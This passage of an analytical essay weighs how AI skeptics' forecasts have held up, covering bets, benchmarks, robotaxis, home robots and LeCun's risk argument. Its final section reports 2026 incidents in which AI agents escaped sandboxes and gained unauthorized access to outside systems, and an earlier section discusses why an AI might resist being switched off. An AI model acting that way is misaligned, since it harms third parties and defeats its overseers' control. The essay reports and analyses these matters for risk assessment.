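Brundage wins only if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of them require Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries, so he needs at least one of those even if AI does everything else. If the ten tasks were independent and equally hard, AI would need about an 89% chance of success on each for him to break even.

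In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, he would lose about $16,000 on average.

### The ten tasks in December 2026

Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. *2025 in AI predictions* graded this correct, though its author thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. On September 2, 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number solved still looked to be "approximately zero".

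| Task | Wording that makes it strict | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film and discuss it | Makes nothing up | No clear public test |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel | "Reliably" | Perhaps possible |
| 3. Write short biographies and obituaries | *New York Times* quality, no obvious hallucinations | No clear public test |
| 4. Learn a new video game in minutes or hours | "Almost any" | Strong on some games, weak on others |
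| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs | No invented cases at all | No clear public test |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of code | "Reliably" and "bug-free" | Not shown |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Little or no human involvement | Not shown |
| 8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Little or no human involvement | Not shown |
| 9. Make Nobel-caliber discoveries | "Paradigm-shifting", little or no human involvement | Arguable, and only in mathematics |
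| 10. Convert proofs into checkable form | "Arbitrary" | Probably possible on the clarified terms |

Marcus's count is most out of date on the tenth task, which concerns proofs. Shortly before Marcus signed the bet, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had received a five-year grant of about £934,000 to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which means translating its proof into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. That project aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, according to *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude formalized the whole proof. *AIProver* (2026) reports that this took 11 days and six billion output tokens. Ignoring input, the computing would cost less than $1 million if the price per million output tokens were below about $167.

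Marcus and Brundage have also made the task easier. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, then discussed a softer version with Ernest Davis, who had framed the original challenge. In that version, the proofs should rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries or that require a limited amount of extra reading. AI would pass by converting all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics.

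AI seems close to that standard. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (November 2026), Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor gave mathematicians a basic set of prompts that they say can formalize any paper under 150 pages, provided it relies on no outside results except those in Lean's main library. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that turns whole research papers into Lean projects, but its developers tested it on 20 papers, all in mathematical optimization, and the bet requires a range of fields.

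People also have to check the translations, because Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that either one matches the original paper. A system could therefore produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Google DeepMind warns in *Formal Papers*, its collection of AI-made formalizations, that people still need to check that the statements are faithful. The collection covers thousands of papers, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI*. Sometimes only a paper's author can settle what a statement means, so the system Blanchet (2026) describes in *PaperFormalizer* stops and asks.

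A perfect score is also hard to get, since a system that converts 96.6% of papers correctly has only an even chance of getting 20 in a row. Still, the judges have to decide what is feasible by the end of 2027, and AI will probably pass the clarified task well before then.

The word "arbitrary" makes the original wording harder to meet. Many proofs depend on definitions and results that nobody has put into a library. Cabannes (2026) tested leading models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources in *AutoformBench* and found that success depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model could build this missing material. Some published proofs are also wrong. *Beyond the Library* (2026), which formalized the main theorems of seven research papers, found a gap in a proof from a leading computer science conference. No system can faithfully convert an invalid proof into a valid one,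 so taken literally the task is impossible. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* more sensibly requires success on 75% of the proofs posted that year in the mathematics section of a major research archive. Traders put the chance at 83% before November 2025.

**Video games.** GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games with its memory intact. This is good evidence for the fourth task, but those games are small puzzle worlds, and the bet covers "almost any new video game". Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog that scored its own January forecasts in August, reports that Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, close to the time a ten-year-old would need. An earlier Claude model had taken months over a similar game. But FireRed isn't new, and there are many guides to it online.

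Slay the Spire 2, a card game released in 2026, is a better test. AI agents won 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher, even with software built for the game. Winning most runs at the basic level is arguably enough to "master the basics", which is all the bet requires. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to learn a complex board game from experience. Nobody seems to have repeated that test with Astra, so the task remains open.

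The sixth task is to reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Leading models can write far more than 10,000 lines, so the outcome depends on "reliably" and "bug-free". Few professional programmers could promise that much code without a single bug, and a judge who takes the words literally might never be satisfied. Manifold runs a market on a milder version, "reasonably" bug-free code in 2029, which stood at 80% before November 2025. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a study that Ars Technica covered in October found that reviewing AI-written code was using up the time it saved. Programmers evidently don't trust the code enough to skip the review, though that is only indirect evidence of how many bugs it contains.

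Tasks involving films, novels, obituaries and legal briefs look easier than proving theorems, but there is less evidence about how well AI does them. In January 2025 Metaculus gave a 99% chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. A fair test would need a novel published after the model was trained, questions from people who had read it closely, and a model without access to reviews.

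The standard for legal briefs is harsh because each brief contains many citations. If a model invents 1% of its citations and puts 20 in each brief, about 18% of its briefs will include a fake case. But software can look up every citation before anyone files the brief, and the bet allows some tailoring. Persuasiveness is harder to check and may well decide the bet.

**Books, screenplays and discoveries.** AI doesn't seem close to winning a Pulitzer or an Oscar. In August, Planned Obsolescence still considered AI agents' writing poor. It had also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI probably wouldn't be able to write a ten-hour text adventure that matched one of the genre's best, and that forecast was holding up.

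The discovery task is Brundage's best chance among the three. Claude did much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, but Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argued that Claude needed months of expert human guidance and doubted that current AI could have done it alone. If he is right, the proof doesn't meet the requirement of "little or no human involvement".

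OpenAI's October results fit that requirement much better, because most came from a single prompt. The judges would then have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery and whether any of the results is "paradigm-shifting". The second question could take years to answer, since a paradigm shifts only when other researchers change how they work.

As of December 2026, a reasonable count is that AI has probably done one task, with two or three others plausible. "Approximately zero" was therefore too low an estimate of what is feasible, but Marcus is still clearly ahead, and AI has 13 months to do seven more. However, forecasts in this area have changed quickly. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that forecasters still expected a proof around 2035 a week before it happened.

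### Bets that other people have settled

Several people who are not risk skeptics have also bet on AI's limits, and some of those bets are already over.

In June 2022 Scott Alexander wrote that image generators would soon learn to follow complicated instructions. A commenter called Vitor replied that truly solving this seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. Alexander bet Vitor $100 that by June 1, 2025, a model would get at least three of five prompts right, with ten tries at each. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, listed the prompts, one of which asked for a library scene in stained glass, where a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its beak.

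Alexander announced victory after three months in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, but that was premature. He did win in 2025, as he explained in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had a strong claim to have won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts.

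Both have a point. A model that gets a prompt right only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, so the terms tested whether a model could ever draw such pictures, not whether it could draw them reliably. But Vitor had agreed to those terms, and Alexander's forecast was much closer to what happened.

Two AI researchers, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, lost a bet they offered in 2022 because they thought some people in their field were far too worried that dangerous AI was only three to seven years away. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would happen before 2026. The milestones included 90% on a benchmark of competition mathematics, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a $1 billion training run and a robot that could wash and put away dishes.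 Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both at least two years before the deadline.

Barnett explained his mistake in a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. He had expected AI to progress too slowly, and he hadn't noticed that existing trends already pointed to a loss. The threshold made this mistake more serious, because the other side needed only two milestones to win. The outcome therefore depended on the two easiest, and a dishwashing robot was irrelevant. Brundage has the opposite problem. He needs eight of ten tasks, so his bet depends on the third-hardest.

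Besiroglu then took the optimistic side against Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto. In March 2025 Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to independently write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. He risked $750 to win $250, so he needed to be at least 75% sure of winning to expect to break even. *2025 in AI predictions* gives the computing budget as $100,000 per paper.

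Litt conceded in August 2026, soon after OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results from Astra. He told Be Giant, in *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, that AI still hadn't written such a paper but that he expected it to very soon. He had wrongly assumed that a model able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. AI was doing excellent work in only a small part of mathematics, and was making up for missing human skills with superhuman ones. That supports Marcus's insistence on words like "arbitrary", because AI can succeed spectacularly in one part of a field while achieving little in the rest.

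### Prizes and the limits of betting

LeCun, Chollet, Ng and Mitchell don't appear to have bet money on their predictions about LLMs. Mitchell came closest in 2022, when she suggested that Marcus and Musk put their bet on longbets.org, a website for long-term wagers. Not betting is weak evidence of doubt, because many confident people dislike gambling and most of the four skeptics' predictions have no agreed test. LeCun does have a lot to lose through AMI Labs if he is wrong.

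Chollet has instead offered prizes through the ARC competition. Unlike a bettor, a prize sponsor usually wants someone to win and collects nothing if nobody does, so a prize is poor evidence of the sponsor's confidence. It can still be evidence of the puzzles' difficulty, because the money encourages people to try them, and a problem that remains unsolved after many serious attempts is probably hard. The unclaimed ARC grand prize is weaker evidence of difficulty, because entries have to work within strict computing limits.

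Knoop made his own bet with Besiroglu, on deep learning versus program synthesis (having a computer search for a program that solves the problem). Traders on Manifold gave Besiroglu an 87% chance of winning.

The stakes in most of these bets are small for the people involved. Losing $100 would hurt Alexander far less than an embarrassing post would, so reputation probably matters more than money. People also choose which bets to accept, usually those where they think the other side has misjudged the odds, and a few bets between friends or online rivals are not a fair sample of what skeptics believe.

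Measurable terms can prevent arguments about who won, because nobody has to judge whether a result was "reliable" or "paradigm-shifting". In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner put up $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound after a crash won't count. At these stakes, both sides would break even on average if MacAskill's side had a 20% chance of winning.

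Bets are least useful on the question of extinction, since nobody could collect if it happened. Usually, the person who expects survival pays first, and the other repays more later if everyone is still alive. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€* describes one such bet, on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. But an ordinary loan also provides money now that nobody would have to repay after extinction. Someone who expects extinction and can borrow at low interest therefore has little reason to offer a skeptic generous odds, so even a sincere believer might refuse the bet.

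## Predictions that held or are still open

Many of the skeptics' predictions have also come true, though these get less attention than the ones that failed. In most of them, skeptics predicted that a known weakness of AI would remain at the end of a given year, or that a technology would arrive later than its makers promised.

### Invented facts

Marcus has repeatedly predicted that LLMs would keep hallucinating, that is, stating invented facts as if they were true. In April 2024 he doubted that AI would be able, by the end of 2025, to write biographies without obvious hallucinations or legal briefs without a single invented case. In his predictions for 2025, he wrote with high confidence that hallucinations would "continue to haunt generative AI".

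"Haunt" is vague, but Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has a test that gives it some content. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name or a date. The model has no search engine or other tools, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. The hallucination rate is

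wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly, rather than declining, on the questions it doesn't get right. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, although it answered only 10% of all the questions wrongly.

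Marcus's forecast for 2025 held. In November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning it gave a wrong answer to 81% of the remaining questions, or about half of all the questions. Grok 4 answered just as many correctly but had a hallucination rate of 64%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best in class*.

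Leading models differed widely by late 2026. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025. But OpenAI's models had already improved before that change. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra.

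A model can get a low rate by often declining to answer. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Argon isn't among the top three on that score, which implies that it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Carbon, which ranks first, got roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers than Carbon (about 66%) but also more wrong ones (18%).

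Hallucination has therefore persisted, as Marcus predicted, but the gap between 4% and 59% suggests that developers can greatly reduce it without abandoning LLMs. It is still unclear whether they can eliminate it without making models decline questions they could have answered.

### Marcus's yearly lists

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct but did not say which one had failed.

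The score is impressive, but many of the predictions were easy. Someone who expected 2025 to look much like 2024 would have done well on most of them. His list included predictions that copyright lawsuits would continue, that few if any radiologists would lose their jobs to AI, and that the US would still have little regulation protecting consumers from generative AI. Four others, about unreliability, hallucinations, reasoning mistakes and unreliable agents, are nearly one prediction.

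The prediction that AGI would not arrive in 2025 held. It was bolder, because it contradicted Musk's forecast for that year. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, but it did not match the breadth of human ability. It failed about half of METR's two-hour software tasks, and it usually guessed when it didn't know a fact.

Marcus has been less strict about his other forecasts. One of his seven predictions for 2024 was that there would be 7 to 10 models as good as GPT-4. He later judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", but on this one he said only that there were many such models, which doesn't show that there were no more than ten. He also thought, with medium confidence, that major AI companies' valuations could well start to fall in 2025. In his next list, he predicted that people would come to see 2025 as the peak of a bubble, though valuations might rise before they fell. Nobody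 can score that prediction until after a crash.

He has admitted some mistakes. He doubted that OpenAI would raise another big round of funding, and when it did, at a valuation of over $150 billion, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He also conceded that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he had feared.

In his list for 2026, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, that home robots would be mostly demonstrations, and that work on world models and hybrid systems would grow. With a few weeks of the year left, the AGI forecast has held so far. The forecast about world models looks right too, given the money LeCun's company has raised. Marcus expected this list to do worse than the previous one because he thought researchers had become more open to new ideas and so might make real progress.

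### Whether bigger models would be enough

Marcus also deserves some credit for his view of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers had found formulas, known as scaling laws, for how much a model's predictions improve as they add data, parameters and computing power. In 2022 Marcus argued that these were generalizations that might stop holding, not laws of nature. He considered himself vindicated in late 2024, when industry insiders began to say that the gains from pure scaling were running out. In February 2025 Fortune published an essay of his with a headline about pure scaling's failure to produce AGI.

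The two sides agreed more than they seemed to, because the scaling-law formulas imply diminishing returns. Each further improvement of the same size takes several times as much computing as the last. They disagreed mainly about whether those improvements would keep bringing important new abilities.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the best-known test of whether making models larger is enough. It was a very large model that did not reason at length before answering, and it scored 0% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. On the earlier version of those puzzles, the big improvement had come from training models to reason, not from size alone.

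But one model isn't enough evidence that pretraining had stopped helping. Reasoning models also start from a pretrained model, so better pretraining may still improve them. The claim that pretraining alone would not be enough has held so far, partly because developers stopped relying only on pretraining.

Marcus and Chollet both warned about this early, but the AI researchers Patel quoted in 2024 came closer to predicting the solution that worked, reinforcement learning.

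Marcus's most perceptive forecast was one of his two low-confidence ones for 2025. He suggested that there might be no huge, across-the-board leap that year. Models like o1 might instead be good at tasks for which developers could create high-quality synthetic data, and only slightly better than GPT-4 at everything else. This anticipated the gap that METR and Epoch AI later found between work that a program can check and work that it can't. He was probably too pessimistic in expecting only slight improvement on other tasks.

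### Agents and paid work

Early in 2025 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, claimed that agents would soon bring a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport reports in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this did not happen, and that the success of coding agents was not matched in any other kind of work. In one case, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu on a real estate website. Marcus had correctly predicted that agents would be unreliable, except possibly in very narrow uses, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce in 2025.

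The Remote Labor Index suggests that the first of these would be a much riskier bet now. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

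Even the best agent therefore fell short of the professional on most projects. The index is also weak evidence about employment, because most jobs involve more than separate digital projects. Marcus still expects AI to affect jobs slowly, but he is careful about the timing. In an April 2026 essay in Fortune, he gave nine reasons why AI "isn't going to take your job (yet)".

### Driverless cars

LeCun's point that household robots and fully autonomous cars lag far behind language models mainly describes the present, so it has no deadline. Whether it is true of cars depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Engineers call a car level 4 if it never needs a person to take over within a particular area and in suitable weather. A level 5 car has no such restrictions, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, noted that nobody claimed to have one.

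Driverless taxis are no longer rare, however. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, served five US cities at the end of 2025 and 14 by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In October it removed the waiting list in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, so that anyone with the app could hail a ride (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that later that month the company was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week.

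The cars also get more human help than passengers can see. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks describes three groups of helpers: customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who can tell a car to do something such as ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers have left open. Waymo doesn't say how often the remote staff step in.

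This arrangement broke down during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they sent staff so many confirmation requests that replies came late, and waiting cars blocked intersections. In May 2026 the company also took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents, according to Brooks.

Among its competitors, Zoox covered much smaller areas in mid-2026, and Tesla's taxis still had a person on board or in a car following behind.

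Marcus correctly predicted that driverless cars would operate in only a modest number of cities in 2025, mainly in good weather. In April 2024 he had also doubted that AI would be able to drive reliably in an unfamiliar place without human help by the end of 2025, and that prediction held too. But some of these limits are disappearing. In January 2026 Brooks pointed out that Waymo had not said when it would serve cities that often get a lot of snow, and by September the company was opening to the public in Denver.

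### Robots in unfamiliar homes

LeCun's comparison fits household robots much better. One task in the bet Marcus offered Musk in 2022 was for a robot to work as a cook in any kitchen. In 2024, Marcus also doubted that AI would clean unfamiliar homes or make coffee in random kitchens by the end of 2025.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, assessed what autonomous robots could do shortly after that deadline. It found that warehouse robots could pick up and move thousands of kinds of objects, probably with over 99% reliability. Companies can arrange a warehouse to suit the robot, but not a customer's home.

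| Task | State in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Folding laundry and tidying | Reasonably reliable, including in some new homes and with new objects |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Unreliable on some parts of the job |
| Cooking | Separate skills such as grilling meat, but no complete recipe for pasta or salad |
| Taking out the trash | Nobody had shown a robot closing a trash bag and carrying it out |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Only fragments, with a person doing the screwing |

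Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, though this matters less if the owner is out. The main problem was that most demonstrations used a robot trained for one task in one place.

Progress has still surprised some experts. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, which he expected to take up to a year and a half. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, including spreading peanut butter and using a key, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Holson had thought useful home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. But Rivière and Denain report that the company's robots succeeded in only about 52% of attempts on average. Holson warned that they might also fail if the table, lighting or sock were different.

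Many of these robots start from models trained on text and images, so they already have some knowledge of what a teapot is before anyone shows them how to lift one. This counts somewhat against LeCun, because it means text has helped with physical tasks, though it isn't enough on its own. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move.

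Marcus's predictions about cleaning and cooking held for 2025, and his forecast that home robots would mostly be demonstrations in 2026 has probably held too.

### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has the best-documented record of any skeptic. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He dated some "by" a certain year, but most "no earlier than" a certain year or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

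The tables in Brooks's mid-2026 review contain 53 predictions, counting each date separately when an entry has several. He has judged 34 of them, including seven he judged before their dates, and 19 are still open. He gives no total for hits and misses.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Almost certain to hold |
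| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | 14 cities in September 2026 | Very likely to hold |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, based on published work | 2023 to 2027 | LLMs took off in 2023, using ideas from a 2017 paper | Debatable |
| A conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context is in use | 2025 | Brooks says this has not happened | Failed |
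| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | By 2026 | Both companies paused their flights | Failed |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city with any pick-up and drop-off point | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by the start of 2025 | Narrowed |

Brooks counts the third prediction as correct, though he admits he had no idea the big thing would be LLMs. A stricter grader would object that LLMs are a form of deep learning, so they can't be what comes after it.

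Whether the last prediction held depends on what counts as driverless. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" what he had described, eight years early, but he doesn't accept that it is driverless, because people help the cars remotely. He has a point, since in 2018 companies were promising cars that needed no such help. He also noticed that Waymo doesn't always pick passengers up or drop them off where they want. But a passenger can now cross San Francisco in a taxi with nobody at the wheel, and most readers in 2018 would probably have thought his prediction ruled this out. He was more generous in judging his prediction about 50 cities, where he agreed to count services with remote help.

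When Brooks gave his early verdict on those 50 cities, he assumed Waymo would reach ten in 2026 and then need to grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo has grown faster than he expected and had already reached 14 by September. But it would still need to add 36 in about 16 months, so Brooks will very likely be right.

Of the 34 predictions Brooks has judged, 24 are only that something will not happen before a given year. Such a prediction counts as correct whether the event happens a year later or never, so a pessimistic enough forecaster could get a nearly perfect score. But Brooks's dates weren't especially pessimistic. He says that many people thought him very pessimistic in 2018, but that overall he turned out to be a little too optimistic. He also tracks 20 predictions about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

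Brooks isn't a neutral judge. He grades his own predictions, and his company, Robust AI, makes warehouse robots that he says work without remote operators. His record is strongest on how slowly physical technology spreads, which he knows from founding several robotics companies. He did not foresee LLMs, so his record provides much less evidence about their limits.

In 2025 he added five predictions for the decade to 2036. One is that the hands of robots in practical use will still be "pathetic compared to human hands". Another is that the useful LLMs will be those that companies control with surrounding software. The first is fairly easy to test, but the second needs a clearer rule for judging whether it came true.

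### What the surviving predictions have in common

Most of the successful predictions are about how often something works, not whether it can ever happen. One new proof refuted the claim that LLMs can't discover anything, but a robot that tidies one living room doesn't show that home robots are reliable. High reliability is also harder to reach when a machine has many things to do. A robot that completes each chore 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting through a day of ten chores without a failure.

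Many of these predictions also concern work where mistakes have serious consequences and practice is slow. A developer can have a model attempt millions of math problems and check the answers automatically. A robot usually learns from people who guide it through a task hundreds of times, and Holson estimates that each step towards working in more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data. Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but Holson couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

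Nearly all of these predictions came with a date, often a close one. Marcus's prediction that hallucinations would persist in 2025, for example, remains correct even if developers solve the problem in 2028. The predictions that failed more often used the word "never" or relied on a supposed built-in limit of LLMs that training could not fix. LeCun's forecast that LLMs will disappear by 2028 is still open only because it isn't due yet.

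A correct forecast for one year is weak evidence that a weakness is permanent, especially when the weakness is shrinking quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, for example, rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. Nobody has reported comparable progress for robots in unfamiliar homes, so the skeptics' doubts about those robots are more likely to last.

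## Which conclusions about risk depend on the failed predictions

A wrong prediction about LLMs weakens a skeptic's conclusion about risk only if the conclusion depends on that prediction. Ng, for example, could keep his estimate of one chance in 10 million even if every skeptical prediction about LLMs had failed. Other skeptics' conclusions are harder to assess, because they mix claims about what AI can do with claims about how it will behave.

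### LeCun's argument

LeCun set out his case at length in March 2024, in an interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Together with his predictions about LLMs, it comes to five premises:

1. LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence.
2. The systems that do will arrive gradually. Nobody will discover a secret and switch on a superintelligent machine. Researchers will build something about as smart as a cat, then improve it.
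3. Intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate.
4. Engineers can make AI safe by giving it objectives that include guardrails, such as obeying people, and by correcting the guardrails when they turn out to be wrong.
5. If someone's AI goes rogue anyway, other people's AI will be capable enough to stop it.

Only the premise about LLMs depends directly on the scored predictions. It has held so far, but two of LeCun's reasons for it have failed, namely his claim about the object on the table and his claim that LLMs can't invent solutions. A third, his argument about multiplying errors, holds only in a narrower form.

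LeCun's conclusion about risk doesn't depend on AI staying below human level. He and Manyika wrote in 2026 that machines would some day match humans in every domain, including science, and that people would "still be their boss". The limits he sees in LLMs matter to his argument because they suggest that human-level AI is further off. In the 2024 interview he expected it to take "at least a decade and probably much more". But Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports him saying it could come within 5 to 10 years, though probably not from LLMs.

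LeCun's premise about guardrails doesn't cover LLMs. He told Fridman that people who call LLMs uncontrollable are right. His guardrails are for what he calls objective-driven AI, which would choose each answer by searching for the one that best meets a stated objective. If LLMs become the most powerful systems instead, his argument gives no reason to expect them to be safe.

| LeCun's premise | Effect of the scored predictions |
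|---|---|
| LLMs will not reach human level | Held so far, but much of the reasoning behind it has failed |
| Human-level AI will arrive gradually | Still plausible, though fast progress leaves less time to fix mistakes |
| Intelligence brings no desire to dominate | None |
| Objectives and guardrails can make AI safe | None for the AI he wants to build, but he never claimed this for LLMs |
| Other AI can stop a rogue AI | Slightly helpful to him, because defenders can also use capable AI |

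### What happens when one probability changes

A simple calculation shows how a skeptic could be very wrong about capability and still be right to consider catastrophe unlikely. The figures are invented and aren't anybody's estimates. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance that very capable AI comes soon, a 2% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 10% chance that this leads to catastrophe:

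0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001

That is one chance in 10,000. If this person raises the first figure to 80% because of the failed predictions, the total becomes 0.0016, or one in 625, which is sixteen times higher but still small.

If the catastrophe were human extinction, a 1 in 625 chance would mean about 13 million expected deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Someone who accepted that probability could still reject predictions of doom, but would have trouble explaining why nobody should worry at all.

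The calculation also assumes that the chance of losing control stays the same. LeCun can't easily make that assumption, because if very capable AI comes soon, it will probably be built on LLMs, and engineers will have had less time to learn how to control it.

| Case | Capable AI soon | Control lost | Catastrophe follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
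| Capability estimate was too low | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0016 |
| Loss of control is also ten times likelier | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.016 |

In the last row, the risk is about 1 in 60. Most of the disagreement about risk is therefore about control, and benchmark scores provide very little evidence about control.

### Does AI need a desire to dominate?

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive for power because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status. They reasoned that evolution gave animals an instinct to survive, but AI did not evolve, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. LeCun often adds that orangutans are almost as smart as humans but have little interest in dominating each other because they are solitary.

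Zador and LeCun did expect people to use AI as a weapon. They thought that at worst, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a world war, but under human command.

They are probably right that intelligence alone doesn't produce a lust for power, but the main argument for AI risk doesn't require one. Stuart Russell's example is a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it has no interest in surviving for its own sake. Money, computing power and freedom from interference would also help with almost any goal. Bengio made a similar point before the Munk Debate.

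A robot would also need to work this out and act on it. A system that can't plan is unlikely to get far in resisting its owners, so it matters here that the claim that LLMs can't plan has failed. But a robot with a reason to resist might still not resist. People could often finish an errand faster by stealing a car, and hardly anyone does, because they care about other things and might be caught. LeCun can make the same argument about AI, but only if the guardrails work.

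### LeCun and the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It was one of several incidents that year in which agents got out of their test environments. LeCun had "zero concerns" about them, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

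A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an error in setting up the environment had given it to them.

Much of the assessment supports LeCun. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

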